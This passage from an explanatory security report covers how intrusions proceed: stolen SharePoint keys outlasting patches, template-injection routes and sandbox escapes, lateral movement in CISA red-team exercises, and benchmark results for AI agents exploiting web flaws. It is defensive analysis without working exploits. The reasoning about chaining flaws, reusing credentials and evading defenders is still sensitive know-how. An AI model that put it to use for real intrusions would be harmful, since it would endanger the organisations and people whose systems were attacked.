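The official severity rating took much longer to change. NVD's *CVE-2021-41773*, the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, originally rated it as a serious threat to confidentiality and no threat to integrity or availability. NIST, which runs the database, raised those two ratings to "high" in February 2026, more than four years later. Organisations that prioritised patches by the original rating would have treated it as only a file-reading flaw. However, CISA had added it to its list of flaws under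 active attack in November 2021, with a two-week deadline to fix it.

Apache's first patch, version 2.4.50, turned out to be incomplete, and the project released 2.4.51 the same week.

### SharePoint: stealing the server's key

In the best-known recent theft of signing keys, in July 2025, attackers broke into SharePoint servers, which organisations use to share documents and run internal websites. They combined a spoofing flaw, which let them past the login check, with another flaw that let them run code, and then took the keys. The attack did not begin with a file-reading flaw. Microsoft lists a related flaw, CVE-2025-53771, as path traversal, but it was a way around the fix for the spoofing flaw. The case is relevant here because the attackers chose to steal keys, and because of how long those keys stayed useful.

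According to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025), the attackers uploaded a small script to read the server's machine keys and send them back. SharePoint uses these keys to sign data that it sends to a visitor's browser and later gets back, such as the state of a half-completed page. When the data comes back, the server checks the signature and turns the data into objects, the same kind of deserialisation that CL0P abused in MOVEit. An attacker with the keys can sign their own data, and the server will accept it. This can let them run code again without the flaw that first let them in.

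Microsoft dates the first attempts to 7 July, a day before its regular monthly update, which only partly fixed the flaws. By 21 July it had released complete updates for all supported versions, but attackers could have taken keys from any exposed server in the two weeks before that. Researchers quoted in CRN's *‘Patching Is Not Enough’ With Microsoft SharePoint Server Attacks* estimated that the campaign had hit at least several hundred organisations. Ullrich, of the security training organisation SANS, wrote that researchers were seeing attackers steal the keys to keep their access after the servers were patched.

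Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) therefore calls it critical for customers to replace the machine keys and then restart the web server, once they have installed the update or turned on a malware-scanning feature that blocked the attack. CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) recommends replacing the keys, patching, and then replacing the keys again. CISA doesn't give its reasons, but the first replacement would cut off anyone who already had the keys, and the second would cut off anyone who stole the new ones before the patch was installed.

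A few months later, attackers got the same kind of key by reading a file. SC Media's *Gladinet TrioFox flaw under active exploitation* describes attacks on Gladinet's file-sharing products CentreStack and Triofox. The attackers could use a file-reading flaw to fetch the machine key from a configuration file, then combine it with an older deserialisation flaw to run code. The file-reading flaw had only a "medium" severity rating, which is reasonable for the flaw alone but understates what an attacker could do with it.

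### What a patch leaves in place

Patching the flaw blocks later malicious requests, but a password that an attacker has already copied remains valid until someone changes or revokes it on every system that accepts it. The vendor usually supplies the same patch to every customer, but only the customer can work out which credentials to replace.

It is hard to know which passwords to change, because the customer often can't tell which files the attacker read. Attackers exploited the Pulse Secure flaw without logging in, and the appliances recorded such requests only if an administrator had turned that setting on. Without good logs, it is safest to assume that the attacker took everything the flaw could expose. CISA therefore advised organisations that found signs of exploitation to change the passwords of all Active Directory accounts, including administrator accounts and the service accounts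 that programs use to log in. Changing a service account's password can break every program that still has the old one, which may be part of why organisations put it off.

Replacing credentials also doesn't remove an attacker who has used them to set up another way in. On some SharePoint servers, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2603 created scheduled tasks and altered parts of the web server to load the group's code. Organisations were advised to patch, replace the keys and restart the web server, but CISA warned that restarting would load the malicious modules again unless someone had first deleted their entries by hand.

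## Why does template injection so often end in code execution?

Template injection often ends in code execution because a template is a small program that the engine runs inside the application. An attacker who injects SQL can usually run commands only in the database, and one who reads files still has to find something useful in them. An attacker who controls a template is already running instructions inside the application, so how far the attack goes depends mostly on what the engine allows templates to do.

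### Data and template source

Template languages typically have placeholders and expressions, along with loops and conditions that control what appears, according to *Understanding Bugs in Template Engine-Based Applications* (Gao, Sun and Sun, 2026). Modern engines translate each template into an intermediate form before using it. Jinja, a popular Python engine, translates templates into Python code. The application then supplies the data, such as a customer's name, and the engine runs the translated template to produce the page.

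The gift-message shop in the earlier example has this flaw only if its code makes the customer's message part of the template, which the engine then translates, instead of passing the message in as data. An ordinary message produces the same card either way, so the developer may never notice the mistake.

James Kettle of the security company PortSwigger presented template injection as a class of flaw at Black Hat USA in August 2015. In the abstract of his talk, *Server-Side Template Injection*, he warns that testers easily mistake it for cross-site scripting, a flaw that runs an attacker's script in other visitors' browsers. Both can start with a page that repeats what the visitor typed, but in template injection the server also evaluates the input.

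Developers also expose template engines on purpose. Kettle's *Server-Side Template Injection* gives the example of a marketing application that lets customers design their own bulk emails, and says that wikis, blogs and content management systems often do something similar. These products can't treat the user's text purely as data, because the user is supposed to be writing a template. Their safety depends on the engine and on who may edit templates.

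Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) point out in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* that, in applications built around a language model, the model's output can also become template source.

### From an expression to a command

The features that make template injection dangerous exist for developers' convenience. Suppose a site shows premium members a different greeting. If templates could contain only simple placeholders, the developer would have to choose the greeting in the application's code and pass in every value separately. It is easier to pass in the whole customer record as an object, which bundles data with functions called methods, and let the template call the method that checks for premium membership.

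In many programming languages, an object gives access to its own class and to other classes the program has loaded. Some of these classes can open files or run operating-system commands, because applications sometimes need to. If a template can follow these connections and call whatever it reaches, an attacker can start from a harmless object, such as a customer record, and reach a function that runs commands.

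Pisu, Maiorca and Giacinto (2024) tested 34 engines in eight programming languages for *An Assessment of the Overlooked Dangers of Template Engines*. For each engine, they wrote a small, deliberately vulnerable program and tried to run code through it. Their results table lists 31 engines with a route to code execution that works or once worked. In 16 of them, the route followed connections between objects. Eight engines had a tag or function that could run code, six ran any code placed between their template markers, and one had an exploitable bug. The paper's conclusion gives slightly different totals of 30 engines with a route, 21 of which still had one.

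These figures describe the engines themselves, so a site that uses one of the 31 is still safe from template injection if it only ever passes visitors' input as data. Some of the routes also worked only in old versions. But the results explain why the flaw is so serious where it exists. Pisu and colleagues write that template injection often leads to code execution while SQL injection rarely does, which fits the engine results, though they didn't count how often either happens in real applications.

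They also disagree with Kettle about who should prevent it. Kettle puts the responsibility on application developers, unless an engine's makers advertise it as safe for templates written by users. The makers of FreeMarker, a Java engine, took a similar view, advising developers in their documentation to treat templates as part of the source code and generally not to accept them from untrusted users. Pisu and colleagues argue that engine makers shouldn't leave security to others, especially since many products now need to let users write templates. Kettle's position is reasonable for a site whose developers write all the templates, but it is much harder to defend for an engine that many developers get with their web framework without choosing it.

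### Full-language, sandboxed and logic-less engines

A full-language engine lets a template contain ordinary program code. ERB, for example, runs Ruby code between its markers, so an attacker who controls an ERB template can run code directly. Jinja has its own, smaller language, but its templates can call methods on objects, and by default this has been enough to reach code execution. When Pisu and colleagues compared the engines, Jinja had about 294 million downloads a month, far more than any other engine they had figures for.

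A logic-less engine fills in values, perhaps with simple loops and conditions, and leaves other decisions to the application. Mustache is the best-known example. Pisu and colleagues did not test Mustache, but they put four engines in a similar group, which limits templates to a small set of operations. They found no route to code execution in two of the four, the Python framework Django's engine and Go's standard engine.

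The other two, Handlebars and Dust, had both allowed code execution at some point. An optional Dust add-on let templates test conditions, which it evaluated as JavaScript. Its developers later removed that feature for security reasons. A restricted language therefore protects an application only if its extensions are restricted too.

Even an engine that can't run code may leak information. A template can normally read whatever the application passes it, so an application that passes in a large object for convenience may expose passwords or keys the page never displays.

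### Why sandboxes have failed repeatedly

A sandbox lets an engine keep a rich template language while blocking its dangerous parts. Before a template calls a function or reads part of an object, the engine checks whether the rules allow it. Some sandboxes block a list of known dangerous names, and others allow only names on an approved list. An approved list is generally safer because anything the developers forget to list stays blocked.

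Both kinds have had gaps. Smarty, a PHP engine, had a secure mode that limited which PHP functions a template could call. Kettle found that templates could still call methods on classes they could reach, and one of these methods could write files. Twig, another PHP engine, had a stricter sandbox, but it exempted some of the engine's own objects from its checks. Kettle used the exemption to call methods on any object that the developer had passed in. Whether an attacker could do serious damage depended on which objects the application supplied.

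The translation step can also fail. Some PHP engines turn templates into PHP files, and a mistake in translation can leave part of the attacker's template in the file as PHP code, where the sandbox's rules no longer apply. Pisu and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Zhao and others in which an automated testing tool found 55 bugs in seven engines that attackers could use to run code despite a sandbox.

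New sandbox escapes continued to appear in 2025, including two recorded under MITRE's category for template injection. The first record, from March, described an oversight in Jinja's sandbox that let an attacker who controlled a template use one of Jinja's built-in filters to escape and run Python code. The developers fixed it in version 3.1.6. The second, from December, described a way around the Twig sandbox in Grav, a tool for building websites, that let a logged-in editor run commands.

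Sandboxes fail repeatedly because their developers have to anticipate every route from a rich template language to something dangerous, while an attacker needs only one they missed. Each new filter or type of object can add another route. Many engine makers added a sandbox only after someone demonstrated an attack, so older versions lack one.

The risk is greatest on platforms that let many customers write templates on shared machines. GitHub Security Lab, which has studied ways around these sandboxes, reports that it compromised the infrastructure of some platforms and could have attacked other customers from there.

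Pisu and colleagues found a sandbox in only five of the 34 engines, although they seem to have left out Jinja's, which developers have to turn on. They found no way out of the sandbox in Pyratemp, but few people use that Python engine, and little-used engines attract less scrutiny. A sandbox is still worth having, because a site running a current version may block attacks that would work on an unprotected engine, but it doesn't make it safe to let strangers write templates on a machine that holds anything valuable.

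### Confluence: code execution without a login

Confluence is a wiki made by Atlassian that companies use for internal documents. Atlassian's advisory *CVE-2023-22527* (16 January 2024) disclosed a template injection flaw that let anyone who could reach a vulnerable Confluence server run code on it without logging in. Atlassian gave it the maximum severity score of 10. There was no workaround, so customers had to update.

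The flaw affected versions that customers ran on their own machines. Atlassian's public ticket lists releases from 8.0.0 to 8.5.3. Sites hosted by Atlassian were not vulnerable. Neither were the most recent supported versions, because routine updates had fixed the flaw before customers knew about it. Tenable's *CVE-2023-22527* reports exploitation attempts by 22 January, six days after the advisory.

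An attacker needed to know only that a victim ran an affected version and that its server was reachable. As with MOVEit, every customer on those versions had the same flawed program, so one exploit would work against all of them.

INCIBE's *CVE-2023-22527* (2024), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's record of the flaw, gives it a score of 9.8. Atlassian gives it a 10, probably because the two scores make different assumptions about whether the damage can spread beyond Confluence. Neither score accounts for what a particular company's Confluence server had access to.

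Some other template injection flaws require more access first. Atlassian's *CVE-2023-22522* (2023), an advisory from six weeks earlier, describes one in Confluence that attackers could exploit only if they could log in or the site allowed anonymous access. In GLPI, which organisations use to track IT equipment, an attacker had to be an administrator, according to an April 2026 record in MITRE's category. But the flaw in Lighthouse Studio, a survey product, required no login. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes CISA's assessment that attackers could automate that attack and that its technical impact was total.

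### How common the flaw is

Nobody has a reliable count of template injection flaws. In late summer 2026, one public database listed 410 vulnerabilities under MITRE's category for template injection, and a related database listed 476. Both totals include some flaws in templates that run in the visitor's browser, which don't by themselves let an attacker run code on the server. Pisu and colleagues say template injection flaws are often filed under broader headings, and the totals leave these out. INCIBE, for example, files the Confluence flaw under injection in general.

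Published vulnerabilities also mostly concern products that many organisations install, so they would seldom include a template injection flaw in a company's own website. Pisu and colleagues list six reports from HackerOne, a platform where companies pay researchers to find flaws, including reports to Uber in 2016 and Shopify in 2018 that each earned $10,000. These reports show that large companies have made this mistake, but six are far too few to estimate how many others have.

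### How well automated tools exploit it

Tools could exploit template injection before language models could. Pisu and colleagues describe one from 2016 that tests whether an input is vulnerable and tries known attacks against 18 engines. A user has to tell it where to test, and it can't handle any other engine. Kettle's advice for an unfamiliar engine was to read its documentation and then explore what the template could reach, and a language model can do both.

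David and Gervais (2025), in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, tested MAPTA, an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5, on the 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications in the XBOW benchmark. In each one, the agent had to find a hidden string of text, given only a web address and a short description. MAPTA solved 11 of the 13 template injection tasks and 5 of the 6 ordinary SQL injection tasks. It solved none of the three blind SQL injection tasks, in which the page doesn't display the query's results and the attacker has to infer them from clues such as the server's response time.

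This pattern is plausible because template injection usually gives immediate feedback. If an expression works, its result often appears on the page, and if it fails, the error message may identify the engine. An agent can use this to correct its next attempt. Template injection can also be blind, but the benchmark results don't show how well MAPTA would handle those cases.

A more specialised system, described in *AWE* (2026), did worse. Its agents, each built for a particular type of flaw, solved 7 of the same 13 template injection tasks. The system was much faster and cheaper overall, but it used a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from its design and how much from the model.

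MAPTA's high score warrants caution. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents on 30 tasks from the benchmark, and the best solved 19, a lower share than MAPTA's 80 of 104. The sample had no template injection tasks, so this result doesn't directly contradict the 11 out of 13. Finding the hidden string also doesn't always require code execution, since reading the right file may be enough. These tests all used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably do better.

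Agents may have more trouble noticing a flaw than exploiting it. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) reports a test of five open-source agents on 50 web vulnerabilities of various types. The best agent exploited 90% of them when told what the vulnerability was, but the agents found only about half when they had to look for themselves. Accidental template injection could be particularly easy to miss. Kettle found that it often gives no visible sign until someone types the template engine's syntax.

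### The three flaws compared

The table compares the usual route from each flaw to code execution. Individual products can differ, as the Apache case did for path traversal.

| Flaw | What the foothold gives | Steps to code execution | Local facts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Queries with the rights of the application's database login | Write a file that another program runs, start a program from the database, or become an administrator of the application and find a feature that runs code | Database product and version, the login's rights, file settings, whether the database shares a machine with the web server |
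| Path traversal | Contents of files that the application's account can open | Find a password or key, use it to log in or forge a session, then find a feature that runs code | File names and locations, where each secret works, whether the attacker can reach that system |
| Template injection | Evaluation of expressions inside the application | Often a single step: call a function that runs code. With a sandbox, escape it first | Engine and version, whether a sandbox is on, which objects the application passes in |

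Template injection often requires the least knowledge of the particular target because an attack on a template engine can work in many applications that use it. Kettle developed a general attack on the FreeMarker engine and reports that it worked unmodified against Alfresco, a corporate content management system, although he chose to expand it into a lasting backdoor. Running code was easy once the template was in place, but only administrators could edit Alfresco's templates. Kettle started from an ordinary user's account, so he had to use a separate cross-site scripting flaw to make an administrator's browser install the template.

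The attacker's code runs with the rights of whichever program processes the template. In Kettle's FreeMarker demonstration, it ran as the web server's service account, not root. On a well-configured server, such an account may do little beyond running the application, although it can usually read the application's database password. If the application runs as root, the attacker controls the whole machine immediately.

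The template may run on a machine other than the web server. The Uber and Shopify reports both involved email, which a company may assemble on a separate machine with access to different data. Gao and colleagues note that engineers also use template engines in Ansible, a tool for configuring servers, and Airflow, which schedules data-processing jobs. A machine that configures hundreds of others is likely to hold credentials for them, so the same flaw could do far more damage there than on a server that only displays a product catalogue.

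## How does an attacker get from one server to the data and the rest of the network?

An attacker who can run code on a web server usually moves on by using connections and credentials the server already has.

### What a compromised web server can reach

The database is usually the nearest target. The attacker can read the application's database password and then send any query the login allows. The database records these queries as coming from the application. A defender might still notice the application requesting every customer's record when it normally requests one at a time, or the web server sending far more data to the internet than usual.

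Larger applications also depend on internal services, such as a search engine or a store of uploaded files. Some of these accept any request from the internal network without a password, because their administrators assumed nobody hostile would be on that network. The application's configuration often lists the services it uses. To find others, the attacker may have to contact many addresses, and monitoring software can fairly easily spot a web server that suddenly does this.

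If the server is a rented cloud machine, the provider may give it its own identity and issue temporary keys to programs running on it, for example so that they can fetch files from cloud storage. A program the attacker runs there can often get the same keys. Depending on the rights administrators gave the machine, the keys may give access to one storage folder or let the attacker create and delete machines across the whole account.

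Keys stored on the server may also give access to services elsewhere. An attacker who finds such a key another way doesn't need the server. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers whose AI agents searched the code-sharing site GitHub for application secrets and used them inside the affected organisations.

To move to another machine, an attacker needs a network route to it and an identity it accepts. To keep working on the new machine, the attacker also needs a way to send it instructions, either directly from the internet or through a machine they already control.

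### Choosing the next step

A large organisation may have thousands of machines, and most hold nothing an intruder wants. The most useful are often those that manage others, such as the server that installs software on every staff computer, or those that administrators log in to. The attacker can identify some of these using Active Directory, the organisation's directory of accounts, computers and groups, which any ordinary user can normally search. Administrators search it too, so a defender needs to know what is normal for each account to recognise a suspicious search.

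An attacker who steals a password may not know which machines accept it. Trying every combination of 20 passwords and 200 machines would take 4,000 login attempts. Failed attempts leave records, and many systems lock an account after a few of them. The attacker is less likely to be noticed if they first work out the likely match from the account's name, its group memberships and records of where it has logged in before. A defender would then see a single successful login, which is suspicious only if that account doesn't normally use that machine.

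The attacker also has to decide whether to take the data within reach or look for more access first. Copying a large database can alert defenders and end the intrusion, but waiting gives defenders more time to notice the attacker. The best choice depends partly on the attacker's aim. CL0P wanted files that MOVEit already held, so it had little reason to go further. A ransomware group that plans to encrypt an organisation's computers needs to reach many of them. A spy may prefer to stay for months and take little at a time.

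### AA24-193A: a federal agency with two separate networks

CISA runs red teams, which attack organisations to test their defences. Its advisory AA24-193A (CISA, 2024) describes an exercise against a large civilian US federal agency. For about five months in 2023 the team imitated a state-backed intruder without warning the agency's defenders. It then spent three months helping them investigate what it had done.

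The team got in through an Oracle web application. A known flaw in it let anyone run code on an application server behind the public website, and the agency had left the flaw unpatched for three months. The team told its contacts at the agency about the flaw soon after getting in, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the patch, and by then the team no longer depended on the flaw. The agency also didn't examine the affected servers thoroughly.

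The server was in a part of the network that ran Solaris, an operating system from Oracle. The team found old backup files on the server that any account could read. One contained the password hash of a privileged service account, and the password was weak enough to guess from a list of common ones. Nobody had used the account for a long time, but it still had root access. The Solaris machines had no central login system, and most had the same local accounts, so the password worked on much of the Solaris network.

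It didn't give privileged access everywhere, because some machines had a different password for the account. The team looked at recent logins and noticed another service account, which a security scanner used to check each machine for vulnerabilities. A mistake in how the scanner started one command let the team capture that account's password, which gave them full control of every Solaris machine.

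The team had access to sensitive web applications and databases in the Solaris network for months, but it could not get into the agency's Windows network because it had no credentials that worked there. CISA criticises the agency for separating its networks poorly, and the team later showed that it could cross between the Solaris and Windows networks undetected once it had Windows credentials.

Several Windows service accounts had weak passwords, and CISA thinks a more persistent attacker could probably have got across by guessing passwords over a long period or using credentials stolen elsewhere. Even so, a skilled team with full control of one network had to find a second way in from outside. If an AI agent stopped at the same point in a test, it might appear to have reasoned badly when there was no working credential for it to find.

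The team entered the Windows network by phishing staff who regularly dealt with the public. It sent them deceptive emails to get them to open a harmful file or link, and one of them did. From that person's computer, the team searched the internal file servers and found a file that a former employee had left in an open IT folder. It held plain-text passwords for several privileged service accounts. One of these accounts had administrator rights over the parent domain, and another had them over most of the servers. Nobody had changed either password in more than eight years.

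The agency's identity-management system slowed the team down by blocking two common ways of reusing stolen logins. But some accounts weren't enrolled in it, including the two most useful ones from the password file.

The team then targeted a jump server, a machine through which administrators manage other machines. The agency had separate jump servers for some types of administrator, but server administrators and domain administrators occasionally shared one. The team waited there for a domain administrator to log in, then took over the session and used it to collect the credentials of everyone in the domain. The most sensitive servers had no noticeable extra protection against someone with domain administrator rights.

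The agency's domain also had trust relationships with the domains of other government organisations, which let accounts from one domain use systems in another. At the first partner, the team cracked a service account's password, but the account had too few rights to help the team move further. The first partner also had a trust relationship with a second, where the team cracked the password of a highly privileged account and gained access to a machine. CISA notes that ordinary audits rarely test such paths because the networks belong to different organisations.

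After five months, the agency didn't appear to be actively investigating the intrusion, despite many signs of it. Its monitoring software had quarantined several of the team's tools, including the first phishing file, but staff didn't review these alerts every day. A fault in another tool produced 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's monitoring tools didn't flag it as abnormal. Solaris administrators spent weeks looking into odd network behaviour, but the central security team didn't know.

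Two other CISA exercises show how much the result depends on the network. In the one described in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, a foothold on a web server at a critical infrastructure organisation led to control of the whole domain. In the other, at a different organisation, requests for a second login step kept CISA's team out of one sensitive system, and the team ran out of time to carry out a workable plan for reaching another (CISA, 2023). That organisation never detected the team, even when the team tried to provoke a response.

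### AA26-237A: two organisations attacked at the same time

In August 2026 CISA published AA26-237A, which compares simultaneous exercises at two organisations that had asked for them. Organisation A was in the government sector and Organisation B was a water utility. CISA used similar methods against both.

At Organisation A, CISA's red team found a web application whose built-in accounts still had their default passwords, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). The team used the application to send phishing emails from an internal address and gained access to four staff computers. Getting into the application didn't require an injection flaw or any other bug, and the access was useful because staff trusted an internal sender.

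From there, a mistake in the organisation's certificate system let the team obtain certificates in other people's names. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, explains that an ordinary user could request a certificate in an administrator's name and then log in as that administrator. The team reached three sensitive business systems with credentials it found in plain text, including database passwords and Amazon cloud keys that never expired.

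Organisation B's defenders reacted much faster. Three employees clicked on a phishing link, and the security team isolated their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*). CISA had to ask its contacts at the utility for access to a similar computer to test the rest of the network.

The team then took over the domain there too, using a service account's password it found in plain text in a configuration file on a software distribution server. The account had powerful rights over a domain controller, one of the servers that run Active Directory. Both organisations therefore appear in the results as fully compromised, but the team got that far at Organisation B only because the utility let it back in, and a real intruder would have had to find another way.

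The team also found a path towards the systems that control Organisation B's physical equipment. It had credentials for a gateway machine on the edge of that network and logged in. But the gateway couldn't make outbound connections to the internet, so the team couldn't set up its usual remote control, and the defenders isolated the machine.

| | Federal agency, 2023 | Organisation A | Organisation B |
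|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | Unpatched web application; phishing for the Windows network | Default passwords on a web application, then phishing | Phishing, then access provided by the utility |
| What let the team spread | Shared local accounts, old service passwords, a shared jump server, trust between domains | Faulty certificate settings, plain-text credentials, cloud keys that never expired | A plain-text service password with rights over a domain controller |
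| What held it up | No credentials for the Windows network; identity management blocked some methods | No significant obstacle reported | Fast isolation of machines; a gateway with no outbound internet access |
| What defenders did | Missed or failed to connect the signs | Dismissed a real alert as false | Isolated the first machines within 20 minutes |

Organisation A had received alerts about the team's activity, but analysts had to find them among thousands of false alarms, many of which were rated more severe. Analysts looked at one genuine alert, from the server that manages staff computers, but couldn't work out who owned the server and marked the alert as false. The team read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed the activity.

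Organisation B was much less successful at protecting its cloud accounts. After taking over the domain, the team used the link between the utility's internal network and its cloud service to log in without anyone's password. It found a disabled account that owned an application with permission to read and send every employee's email. It turned the account back on, gave itself a new credential for the application, and could then open all the mailboxes from the public internet. Paganini notes that the defenders flagged some of this activity, but only after the team was in the cloud.

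Microsoft offers a feature that restricts when and from where an application's identity can log in, similar to the limits companies already place on staff logins. Neither organisation used it, and Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026) reports that CISA's red team has never seen an organisation that did. Both also lacked a process for cancelling stolen login tokens, so a defender who isolated an infected computer might leave the intruder's cloud session open. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary from the water industry's security body, likewise says that catching an intruder quickly on the on-site network doesn't automatically protect the cloud accounts.

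### Why old passwords matter more than new flaws

Once inside, CISA's teams got far without exploiting new software flaws. At the federal agency, one published vulnerability gave access to the Solaris network, but the team made most of its later progress through passwords and accounts. The Hacker News lists five weaknesses that CISA blamed for Organisation A's compromise, none of them a missing patch: two bad settings in Active Directory, plain-text credentials, permanent cloud keys and applications with too many rights.

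An attacker can use a reused password on every machine that accepts it, whatever software the machine runs. An attacker who relies on software flaws may need a different one for each machine, because each flaw works only against certain versions of one product. Logging in with a password is also unlikely to crash anything. Keeping every program up to date does not reduce an organisation's exposure to reused passwords.

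Administrators often don't know where all their passwords are. After a suspected breach of old Oracle cloud systems, CISA (2025) warned that embedded credentials are hard to discover and can give an intruder long-term access. The passwords in the federal agency's file still worked after the employee who wrote it had left.

Trust between systems also lets a weakness in one place affect machines whose own administrators did nothing wrong. The second partner organisation had a weak password, but the team could use it only because of trust relationships that began in someone else's network. Similarly, Organisation B's cloud service accepted logins from an internal domain that the team already controlled.

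These are only a few exercises, and red teams may prefer stolen credentials because using them attracts little attention and is unlikely to damage a working system. Real intruders also exploit flaws in internal software. The exercises show that an intruder often doesn't need another flaw after getting in, but they can't show how often real intruders use one.

### How quickly human intruders move

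Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first machine to a second. In 2026 the security firm CrowdStrike put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes. The figure comes from the firm's own cases, so it may not represent organisations in general. It also covers only intrusions that spread, so it doesn't show how often criminals manage to reach a second machine.

Organisation B isolated all three computers in less time than that, though an intruder somewhat faster than average could have moved on from the one that took longest to isolate. Speed hardly mattered at the federal agency, because nobody stopped the team for five months. Attackers also have more to do after reaching a second machine. Even the fast-moving Check Point attackers needed a few hours to take the main Active Directory database.

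Defenders may now have less time than these figures for human attackers suggest. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (December 2026) reported that attackers were using AI agents to work faster and against more targets, while still using the same techniques and exploiting the same kinds of weakness as before.

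## How much of the work depends on the particular system under attack?

Most intrusion techniques work against many organisations, but an attacker needs some knowledge of the target to use them. CISA's red team knew how to crack weak passwords long before it attacked the federal agency, but it couldn't have known which of the agency's old files contained a crackable hash.

### General, product and local facts

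The facts that a chain depends on fall into three groups:

- General facts are the same everywhere. For example, applications have to keep their database passwords somewhere, and people reuse passwords.
- Product facts are the same for every installation of one version of a product, such as where it keeps its configuration file. An attacker who can tell which product the target runs can look these up.
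- Local facts are true of only one organisation or machine, such as the rights an administrator gave a login or the contents of a forgotten backup.

Manuals and published security research cover most general facts and many product facts, so a language model trained on such text can often supply them before an attack begins. Its training data is unlikely to include a particular company's firewall rules, so an agent has to discover them during the attack.

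Default settings are product facts that help an attacker guess local ones. For example, MySQL's standard Linux packages confine exported files to one folder. A company's administrator may have changed that setting, but the default is a good first guess.

The security industry's standard severity score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, now partly records how much an attack depends on the target. Tenable explains that version 4.0 added a measure called Attack Requirements, which is "present" if an attack works only on targets that meet specific conditions. For example, an administrator may need to have set up a file-transfer program in a certain way. The measure is binary, so it can't show what share of customers meet the condition.

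### A fictional booking site

Larkfield is a fictional company that rents out holiday cottages. Its website runs a packaged booking program that many small travel firms use. The program's search page has an SQL injection flaw that lets an attacker read the database but not change it. The attacker wants Larkfield's payroll, which is on a separate accounts server.

The attacker plans to copy a logged-in manager's session token, use it to open the administration pages, and install an extension that runs code on the web server. The attacker then hopes to find a password on that server that also works on the accounts server.

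| What has to be true | Kind of fact | How the attacker could find out | If it isn't true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A database can mistake input for part of a query | General | Known in advance | SQL injection would not exist |
| This version of the booking program has the flaw | Product | Identify the version and look up its flaws | The attacker needs another way in |
| The program stores session tokens in a usable form | Product | Study a copy of the program | The attacker has to crack a password or find another way to log in |
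| Administrators can install extensions that run code | Product | Read the manual | The attacker controls only the booking program |
| A manager is logged in | Local | Read the stored sessions | The attacker waits |
| The administration pages are open to the internet | Local | Try to open them | The token is useless from outside |
| A password on the web server works on the accounts server | Local | Search the files and try what turns up | The attacker needs another credential |
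| The firewall lets the web server reach the accounts server | Local | Try to connect | The attacker has to go through another machine |

The attacker can work out the general and product facts by running a copy of the booking program on their own machine. If Larkfield's own developers had written the program, the attacker would have no copy and would have to work out how it behaves from the outside.

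The local facts vary a lot in how hard they are to establish. A manager will probably log in sooner or later, and checking whether the administration pages are open takes one request. The password is much harder to find, because the attacker doesn't know which file it is in, whose it is, or whether it exists.

How much the local facts matter also depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal who will accept any travel firm's payroll can try the same attack on 200 firms and give up wherever a local fact doesn't hold. If each of the four local facts held at half the firms, independently of the others, the chain would be possible at about 12 of them, and the criminal would need to reason very little about any one firm. Someone who wants Larkfield's payroll in particular has to find a way around every obstacle there.

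### The odds of finishing a chain

Even if every precondition holds, an agent can make a mistake at any step. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the agent completes the whole chain with probability *pⁿ*. At 0.8 per step, it completes five steps about 33% of the time and ten steps about 11%.

If an agent completes each of *n* steps with probability *p*, its chance of completing the whole chain at least once in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)ᵏ. At *p* = 0.8, three attempts raise that chance to about 70% for five steps and 29% for ten.

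Retrying individual steps helps far more. An agent that notices when a step has failed and can try it up to three times completes each step 99.2% of the time.

| Chance of success at 0.8 per step | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at the chain | 33% | 11% |
| Three independent attempts at the whole chain | 70% | 29% |
| Up to three independent attempts at each step | 96% | 92% |

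A real network may offer more than one route, and two separate five-step routes would give a 55% chance of success without any retries. But a failed attempt can lock an account or alert a defender, and an attacker can't reset a real network as researchers reset a cyber range.

In May 2025 Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, showed that similar reasoning roughly fitted agents' results on 170 tasks, mostly in software but some in cybersecurity. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

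Nine months later, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted a correction from Gus Hamilton, who had found that every model's failure rate fell as a task went on. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, and worse on short ones. Intrusions may well follow the same pattern, because an attacker who gains administrator rights often finds the remaining steps easier. The multiplication is still a useful first approximation, but it probably overstates the difficulty of very long chains.

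### Why more attempts may not help

Retries help only if the chain can work at all. If Larkfield's firewall blocks the web server from reaching the accounts server, every attempt an agent makes at that connection will fail.

Suppose an attacker tries a five-step chain on 100 companies, and 40 of them lack a precondition for it. At the other 60, each attempt has a 33% chance of success, so one attempt per company gives about 20 successes. Someone who saw only that 20% average and treated every attempt as an independent 20% chance would expect ten attempts per company to succeed at 89 companies. The true figure would be 59, and no number of attempts could raise it above 60.

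Similar effects appear even in tests where every task is solvable. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why, using language models' attempts at mathematics problems. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Progress across a set of problems is much slower, because a single attempt has almost no chance of solving some of them, and these make up a growing share of the problems left unsolved.

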